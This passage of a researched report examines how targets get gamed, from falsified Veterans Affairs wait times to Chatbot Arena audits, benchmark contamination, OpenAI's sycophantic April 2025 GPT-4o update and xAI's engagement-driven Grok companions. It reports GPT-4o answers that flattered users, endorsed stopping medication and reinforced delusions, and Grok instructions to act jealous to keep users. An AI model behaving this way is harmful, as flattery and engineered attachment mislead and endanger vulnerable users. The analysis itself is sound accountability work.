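The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, set a goal in 2011 of seeing patients within 14 days. It measured the wait from the date the patient wanted to be seen, which staff typed in. A clerk could find the first free appointment, perhaps three months away, and enter that day as the patient's preference, which made the recorded wait zero.

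In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs checked the records of 226 patients in Phoenix, Arizona. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for their first primary-care appointment, but the true average was 115 days. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official electronic list. Reported waits were a factor in managers' awards and salary increases.

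A whistleblower had alleged that as many as 40 patients died while waiting. The inspector general found harmful delays in care. Some of the affected patients had died, but the inspector general could not say conclusively that the delays caused their deaths. The evidence that waiting times were falsified is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the medical consequences.

The department also audited its facilities across the country. Auditors interviewed scheduling staff, 13% of whom said they had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient had asked for. The auditors concluded that the 14-day target had been unattainable because of growing demand and poor planning for the staff and other resources it required. The department then removed the target from managers' performance contracts.

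Managers in England and at Veterans Affairs faced similar pressure over similar measures, yet English patients actually did wait less. Differences in capacity may explain part of this, because a manager who can open another clinic has an honest way to meet a target. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two systems directly. The explanation still suggests that a lab should ask, before setting a launch date, whether its testers can finish in time.

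### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

In 2009, before the Wells Fargo and Veterans Affairs scandals became public, psychologists and management researchers were debating what such cases prove. Ordóñez and colleagues claimed that goals cause systematic and predictable harm, that the harm often outweighs the benefit, and that managers set goals far too readily. They recommended treating goals like prescription drugs and proposed a warning label with ten questions, including how the goal might affect risk-taking and whether it was too narrow.

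Their cases included Continental Illinois, an American bank whose chairman announced in 1976 that within five years it would lend as much as any other bank. It bought risky loans from smaller banks to reach that target, and eventually needed a government rescue. At the disk-drive maker Miniscribe, employees shipped bricks to customers to meet a delivery target.

Locke and Latham defended their theory in an article that CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* describes as a little nasty for an academic journal. They complained that the critics' case consisted largely of anecdotes and told the critics to stop acting as "reporters with an axe to grind". They argued that the harms came from goals that managers had chosen or supervised badly, and that ordinary precautions such as controls and ethical leadership could prevent them. They accepted the 2004 experiment on goals and cheating, but questioned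 whether its finding was typical.

In their rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) agreed that anecdotes don't prove causes and that the cheating result was not typical. They argued that it was rare because most experiments on goals gave people no chance to cheat. They compared the anecdotes to early reports of heart attacks among people taking Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker later withdrew. In their view, such reports can justify caution and further research before anyone has proof. They added the example of General Motors, whose executives wore lapel pins reading "29" in 2002 to promote a goal of 29% of the American market. The company then offered costly discounts to win sales, and by 2009 it was close to bankruptcy. In *Science and Ethics*, Latham and Locke (2009) continued the argument over what should count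 as evidence against setting goals.

Locke and Latham were right to distrust the anecdotes. General Motors had many other problems, and nobody knows how it would have fared with a different goal. The Ford Pinto account is also less certain than management writers suggest. Ordóñez and colleagues say that Ford decided lawsuits over fires would cost less than fixing the car. In 1991 the legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out that the famous calculation came from a document for regulators about fires after rollovers. The calculation covered cars in general and did not estimate what lawsuits would cost Ford.

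The critics were right that experimenters would find more cheating if they looked for it, at least when money depends on the target. Records from Chicago and economics journals also support the claim that the harm is predictable, because people distorted results where they had the most to gain and the most freedom to act.

Locke and Latham's point about badly chosen goals is harder to assess. Wells Fargo's quotas and the 14-day wait were bad goals, and some managers knew this at the time. But if people call a goal bad only after it has caused harm, no evidence could show the theory is wrong. The defence is useful only if people can identify bad goals in advance, and the critics' warning label is one attempt to help them do so.

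Neither side had the evidence to show whether managers set too many goals. That would require adding up the benefits and harms of many ordinary targets. Scandals can't provide that total, because quotas that work, unlike those at Wells Fargo, rarely attract an inquiry. In 2018 the head of the agency that regulates national banks told the US Senate that a review of more than 40 other banks had found no systemic problem with unauthorised accounts. Studies of a whole population, such as the search of Chicago's classrooms, avoid this selection bias, but they count only the distortion their methods can detect.

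## Audits of benchmark scores and leaderboards

AI labs announce benchmark scores when they launch a model but seldom publish every test run behind a score. Outsiders can still check some scores by retesting the released model or searching a leaderboard's records. They have looked especially closely at the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where visitors compare AI models.

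### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a request and receives answers from two anonymous models. The site reveals their names only after the visitor has voted for one of them or declared a tie. A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, the site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method similar to the rating system for chess players. It finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes, on a scale where the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

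chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of votes, and one that is 10 points ahead about 51%.

On leaderboards that rank models by visitors' votes, visitors ask whatever they like, so a lab can't simply train its model on a fixed set of answers. But the votes record which answer a visitor preferred, and a visitor can prefer a friendly, confident answer that is wrong.

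### The two versions of Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. To promote one of them, Maverick, Meta cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable one. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena's operators, then called LMArena, said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

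In testing, the downloadable version of Meta's Maverick ranked below several older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post that put it in 32nd place.

Meta said it experimented with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena replied that Meta's reading of the policy was not what it expected from labs, and updated the policy. Visitors had preferred the experimental model's answers, so a recount of the votes would have found nothing wrong, but the score was misleading because Meta used it to advertise a different model.

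### The best of many variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena in the month before the launch. They combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers, with a sample they collected themselves between January and March 2025. To collect it, they ran a program that started 5,864 comparisons on the site and asked the anonymous models who they were. This did not affect the ranking, because Arena discards votes when a model has revealed its identity.

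"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced ten private models to Google and seven to Amazon, and found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified models by asking them who made them, and a model can get this wrong. The sample also coincided with Meta's launch, so it may have missed the months when other companies tested the most models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had asked Arena in 2024 why one of its models appeared so rarely.

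A company could test many variants, release the one with the highest score, and keep the other scores private. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants. Each score contains some random error, and the typical size of that error is called the standard error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will be 2.0 standard errors too high on average.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants inflates the score by an amount that depends on the number of votes. If a model meets equally good opponents and there are no ties, the standard error of its win rate after 1,000 votes is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Near a win rate of 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 Arena points, so the standard error of the score is about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will therefore look about 22 points better than it is.

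| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess in the best score, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

In its reply to the audit, Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It added that new votes reduce the effect of luck. If the best of 27 variants receives 3,000 more votes after its release, the expected excess in its combined score falls from 13 points to about 6.

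Singh and colleagues give much larger figures. In one passage they give about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. These figures come from simulations in which some variants are better than others. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's operators object that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. They also argue that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

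Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. Chance would often produce a 17-point gap, so the result fits both sides' accounts, and it shows that luck can move a model several places when scores are close. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance would rarely produce a 38-point gap, so Arena's voters probably preferred one version.

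Luck adds little to a model's Arena score once the model has several thousand votes. A company gains more by finding or training a version that voters like, which is a real improvement on Arena but not necessarily elsewhere.

The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. Arena says that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that created the site, published a policy describing how to test an unreleased model, but a developer could easily have read it without realising that a rival might be testing 27 models at once. Arena promised only after the audit to state explicitly that developers could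 test several variants, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included such a statement.

### Training on visitors' questions

Each variant on the site also collects visitors' questions, which its developer can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data from Arena, Google's received 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

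Recent Arena questions are useful for training because some are asked again. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To measure how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their final training data came from Arena. They used an AI judge to compare each version's answers to 500 difficult Arena questions with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

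| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena objected that an AI judge and a fixed set of questions can't show how much a model would gain with human voters. This is a fair caveat to the 112% figure, although Singh and colleagues report a very high correlation between results on these questions and Arena's own rankings. The experiment is better evidence that the gain was narrow than that other abilities were neglected, since the version with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points on MMLU. It shows what a company could achieve with the data, but doesn't establish that Google or OpenAI used it this way.

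### What Arena changed

Arena has since tightened several rules. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants to list a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and public models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public one. This closes the loophole that Meta used. Arena also labels scores based on pre-release votes "preliminary" until it has enough new votes.

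Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models on Arena had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the official list of retired models contained only 47. This can distort the ranking, because a model that no longer appears in comparisons keeps a score based on the questions visitors used to ask. Arena now publishes a list of every model it has retired from voting.

Arena still allows developers to test many variants, withdraw them and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Willison agreed that hiding the losing scores encourages companies to game the leaderboard, and added that it conceals useful information about how well they are doing. Arena has a commercial reason to resist these changes because it supports itself by selling evaluations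 to customers that include AI labs.

### Contaminated tests and a secret sponsor

Tests with fixed questions are more vulnerable to contamination, in which the questions or answers end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because labs train models on text from across the internet and many tests are public. Researchers can look for it by hiding part of a test question and asking a model to fill the gap. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 supplied hidden MMLU answer options in 57% of cases, well above chance. Such a result suggests that the model has seen the test, but not that anyone trained it on the test deliberately.

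A lab can also train on problems that closely resemble those in a test without copying them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports suspicions that developers do this for SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real faults in public software. In February 2026, when progress had already slowed on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known version that OpenAI had helped create, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other labs to do the same. OpenAI had found that leading models, including its own, could recall details of some problems or their original solutions. It had also found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 59% of the 138 problems it examined, all of which one of its models often failed. When a test rejects correct solutions, remembering the expected one can help a model more than programming well.

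The dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was about who had access to the test. The research group Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write the problems, and OpenAI paid for the work. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Epoch AI later confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set held back for checking.

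Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, and secrecy does not make a score false, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they say that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation. The secrecy did prevent readers from judging how far to trust the result. OpenAI had announced a score of over 25% for o3, but the public version scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, and the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap is therefore weak evidence of contamination, but it is another case in which the advertised score did not apply to the product customers received.

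### How many tests a lab would have to train on

Many leaderboards combine dozens of tests, so training a model on one of them would not necessarily put it first. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated, for each model, the smallest number of tests a lab would have to train it on to put it first overall. They treated each test as a voter who ranks the models, and training on a test as a bribe that moves one model to the top of that voter's list.

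The number of tasks a model needs to train on depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines results. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks and results for 4,507 models, the median model needed to train on 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged the scores and 22 if it used the mean win rate (the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks). On MMLU, which has 57 subjects and results for 22 models, the median model needed to train on 16 subjects under average scores and 44.5 under the mean win rate.

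Average scores are easier to manipulate than mean win rates because a large gain on one task can make up for small deficits on many others. For example, a model that trails the leader by an average of 3 points on 24 tasks is 72 points behind in total. If training on two of those tasks raises its score on each from 60 to 100, it gains 80 points and takes the lead. Under the mean win rate, a perfect score on a task earns no more credit than a narrow first place.

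These medians include many weak models, and a lab whose model is already near the top would need fewer tasks. The calculation also assumes that training on one task has no effect on the others. Gordienko and colleagues prove that choosing the best tasks to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a developer may still easily find a choice that works on a particular leaderboard. Their results show how vulnerable a leaderboard is, but don't measure how often labs exploit it.

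### One model with two scores

The conditions of a test can matter as much as the questions. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1%. Suppose a lab's model scores 100% on a setup the lab adapted for it but 70% on the standard setup, where a rival's model scores 80%. The lab can advertise the higher number, even though the rival's model does better when both are tested under the same conditions.

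Both of the first model's scores are correct in this example. The higher score shows what the model can do in favourable conditions, which is useful to a customer who can reproduce those conditions. The lower score is the fairer basis for comparing labs. Readers can tell which kind of score they are looking at only if whoever announces it also describes the setup.

### Real gains

Wohnig and colleagues, who are severe critics of current benchmarks, accept that public leaderboards have spurred significant breakthroughs.

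A benchmark can overstate every model's ability and still show which ones are better. Image recognition researchers competed for years on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models finished in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had only learned to exploit the old images, the newest models should have lost their lead on the new test.

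This counts against the idea that a famous benchmark soon stops measuring anything useful. It doesn't prove that the competition caused the progress, because researchers also gained faster computers and better methods over the same years. Testing on new photographs also can't show what ImageNet researchers neglected in order to compete at recognising photographs.

### Accounts of pressure at Meta

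None of these audits observed how people inside a lab made decisions. Meta's 27 variants might have come from a team ordered to top the leaderboard, or from one that wanted to know which version people liked. The outside evidence would be the same in both cases, so any claim about pressure has to rest on accounts from people who were there.

The best-known account comes from Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and sidelined the company's whole generative AI organisation.

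LeCun was a senior insider speaking under his own name, and his account fits what the Arena case had already revealed. But he had recently said that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements about the company's research. His remarks support the charge that Meta selected favourable versions, but he did not say that it trained models on test answers. Zuckerberg's anger, if LeCun describes it accurately, is some evidence that he had not ordered the manipulation, though an executive might also react that way to public embarrassment.

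Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduces a version of an anonymous April 2025 post whose writer claimed to have worked on Llama 4 and to have asked to resign. The writer alleged that the internal model kept falling short of the best open models, and that company leaders suggested mixing benchmark questions into its later training to make the results look acceptable. The writer also said the company might stop investing if the team missed a deadline at the end of April.

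The laboratory experiments suggest that cheating is likely in a situation like this, with a hard target, a deadline and a serious consequence for missing it, but nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote the post or whether the events took place. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the claim about training on test sets was "simply not true and we would never do that". In The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, he attributes the uneven early results to how outside services were running the models, which Meta had released as soon as they were ready. That could explain poor performance in the first few days, but not why Meta had advertised the score of a version that nobody could download. Meta does not appear to have published the scores of its other variants or the targets it gave the team.

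## User approval and usage targets: a company post-mortem and its employees' accounts

Arena's visitors vote on answers from many companies' models. OpenAI also collects votes from its own users, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. In April 2025 it used these votes to train an update and to judge whether the update was ready. OpenAI published a post-mortem on 2 May, a week after the launch. That November, an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *The New York Times* reported much that the company had left out.

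### OpenAI's account

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI explains that its engineers make such updates by training the model on examples of ideal answers and then using reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights shape the model's behavior.

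The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of merit.

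OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers can show how changes that are harmless separately might do damage together. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each move 20 percentage points of weight to user approval would therefore look fine when tested separately, but together they would favor the flattering answer.

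Before launch, the model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Expert testers had some doubts, but OpenAI says these were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch sycophancy toward ordinary users.

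OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' judgement alone, and launched it because the trial users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

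### What employees added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned that staff called the winning candidate HH. Four employees said that trial users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI did not disclose the return rate in the post-mortem.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also did a "vibe check" of HH. A member said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

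| Question | OpenAI's post-mortem | *The New York Times*, from its interviews |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong in training? | User feedback and other changes weakened the primary reward signal | OpenAI gave too much weight to conversations that users had liked |
| How did trial users respond? | They seemed to like the model | They preferred its answers and came back more often |
| What worried the testers? | Mostly tone and style | Excessive validation and eagerness to keep the conversation going |
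| Did OpenAI have a test for sycophancy? | Not in the launch process | Staff were still working on one |
| Why did OpenAI launch? | Trial users had responded well | Performance metrics won out over the testers' judgement |
| What replaced the update? | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic |

The two accounts agree on the fault in training, the missing test and the reason for the launch. They are not fully independent, because some employees spoke with OpenAI's approval and all of them could have read the post-mortem first.

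The disagreement about the testers matters more because, if the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning about the fault that made it withdraw the update days later. Both accounts could still be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it as a test result. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Testing for sycophancy was also feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

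### Training on approval and choosing by approval

User approval changed the model during training, through small adjustments over many answers, and then helped managers choose among a few finished models before the update launched. A lab could make either mistake without the other. It could train a model without any user feedback and still release the most flattering of five candidates, or it could train on thumbs-up clicks and then reject the resulting model.

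OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks both to train the model and to judge it in an A/B test, which made the test a poor check on the training. A model that has learned to earn those clicks should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. The testers' unease was more informative because they were not just reporting whether they had enjoyed an answer.

Training and the choice of which version to release also need different remedies. Engineers can correct the training by giving user feedback less weight or by collecting it differently. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes a request and judges the answer. Someone who has just described their own business plan has a reason to prefer praise that a stranger comparing two assessments of the plan lacks.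 But better feedback would not correct the choice of release if managers still picked whichever version brought people back most often.

Lambert thinks the managers' choice reflected a habit common among AI researchers, who spend their careers improving scores and find it risky to rely on gut feeling. With perhaps hundreds of measurements to look at, they can easily assume that nothing important is missing.

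Lambert reports that many respected people in the field suspected OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and reversed course only because users complained. Lambert disagrees, partly because leading people who train model behaviour at various labs indicated that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This is compatible with the employees' account of HH, since the people who train a model may not think about retention while a product team tracks it daily and helps decide which model to release.

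Rare harms would have been hard to detect even in a trial of a model with no such training. In an analysis after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. If one version of a model raised this rate by a fifth in a trial with 100,000 people per version, about 84 users of that version would show these signs, compared with 70 users of the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. OpenAI would not have seen even this gap in April 2025, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

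### Which harms belong to which version

Users posted alarming answers from the April update almost immediately. Fortune reported that when one user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes an answer that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. These reports show what the model could write, but a screenshot can omit earlier instructions, and the reports do not establish that anyone was harmed by following the answers. OpenAI had fully withdrawn the update within about five days.

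Some of the most serious cases began before HH came out. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. That month, Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from sharing his intentions with his family. He died on 11 April, two weeks before HH's release, so HH cannot have contributed to his death, though an earlier version of GPT-4o may have.

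The rollback did not solve the problem either. OpenAI returned to GG because that version had made gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic, and GPT-4o remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Few of these cases probably depended on HH, because it was available so briefly. It is also hard to tell how many of these people would have had a crisis without a chatbot.

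Plaintiffs have alleged other harms in lawsuits. In April 2026 a woman alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and its attorney general said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, Fortune (2026) reported. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, won users' trust and then reinforced their delusions, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it focuses on product safety and has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", but conceded that no system is perfect.

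The states' central claim is about OpenAI's intent, which the post-mortem can't settle. OpenAI admitted to misreading user approval, but not to seeking agreement at users' expense. An internal document showing that OpenAI set a return-rate target for the update, or dismissed Model Behavior's objection because of such a target, would be much stronger evidence of intent than the harmful conversations.

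### Code Orange

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", the middle of OpenAI's three levels of urgency for improving its products, according to Quartz. Turley told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the message, which linked to the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

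According to the message, the same product was both safer and less popular, so an employee might have concluded that making the chatbot warmer and more agreeable was the quickest way to gain users. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health issues, and the company let customers choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". The timing is consistent with pressure for growth but does not show that the 5% goal caused the change, and a choice of tone does not necessarily make a model dishonest. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether it reached the goal.

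OpenAI already had reason to doubt that more use meant more benefit. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and a spokesperson said it watches return rates because people come back to a useful product.

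A goal for daily users is also safer than one for time spent. Someone who looks up a recipe each morning counts as much as someone who talks to ChatGPT for eight hours, so OpenAI could reach the 5% goal without lengthening anyone's conversations. But emotionally dependent users reliably return every day, and they are counted the same as people who return because ChatGPT is useful.

In December, Altman raised the alert to "code red". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he called for an eight-week pause in side projects such as the Sora video generator. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI also postponed advertising and an expanded shopping service, both of which it was counting on for revenue. The company was therefore willing to give up income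 to improve ChatGPT.

The same memo called for "better use of user signals" and for OpenAI to be "at the top of things like LM arena". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, interprets this as a bid for engagement even if it meant more sycophancy. That goes beyond the memo's wording, since "better use" could also mean giving user feedback its proper weight. Still, thumbs-up data had helped cause the April failure seven months earlier, so the risk of a repeat depended heavily on whether OpenAI's new safeguards were working.

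### Did the new safeguards hold?

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It promised to act on testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add a sycophancy test to the launch process, give spot checks more weight, explain known limitations with each update, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

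The test for sycophancy seems to have reduced it. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, according to OpenAI figures in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI chose these measures and calculated the results itself. Independent tests offer some support. In October 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

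The clearest 2026 case of objections stopping a launch was OpenAI's erotic "adult mode". Altman announced it on X in October 2025 without telling OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The company's wellbeing council, which OpenAI says includes psychologists and a former paediatrician, unanimously opposed it. OpenAI's age checks also mistook about 12% of minors for adults, which could have exposed about 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 to the feature. OpenAI delayed the launch twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported.

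Adult mode shows that OpenAI could give up a feature likely to attract users, but it is an imperfect test of the promise. The objectors could cite a measured failure in the age checks, and investors have influence that a team of testers lacks. In April 2025, by contrast, the numbers looked good and the only argument against launching was the testers' judgement. OpenAI does not appear to have published an example since then of blocking a launch in those circumstances.

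OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections and parental controls. By October, Common Sense Media had tested it extensively, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). These findings cast doubt on the safeguards, but not necessarily on the promise about testers, since OpenAI's staff may not have noticed the same failures before the launch.

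Internal company documents may eventually settle the question. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI records on how the company maintains user engagement and on its models' sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. OpenAI said it was cooperating with the wider investigation by a coalition of states, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported.

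### Time spent with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, used a riskier measure. In 2025 Musk repeatedly championed "user active seconds", a count of how long people spent talking to Grok, two people told *The Washington Post*. One user who stays an extra hour raises this total as much as sixty users who each stay an extra minute, so the measure gives a company a reason to hold on to its most attached users. The *Post* article, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, does not report any target for staff or any penalty for falling short.

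The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X. The documents include instructions for Ani, a sexualised companion character, to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Instructions for other companions called for a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". These instructions are the strongest evidence in the investigation because they record how xAI designed the characters and do not depend on a former employee's memory.

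xAI also loosened its rules on sexual material. It had advised several teams to skip such content so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by summer 2025 that advice had changed. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could allow users to make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of the year, xAI's own AI safety team consisted of two or three people.

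In December xAI built its image editor into X. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images over the 11 days from 29 December, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. Daily downloads of the app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", and neither he nor xAI answered the newspaper's detailed questions. X later announced restrictions on sexualised images of real people where such images are illegal.

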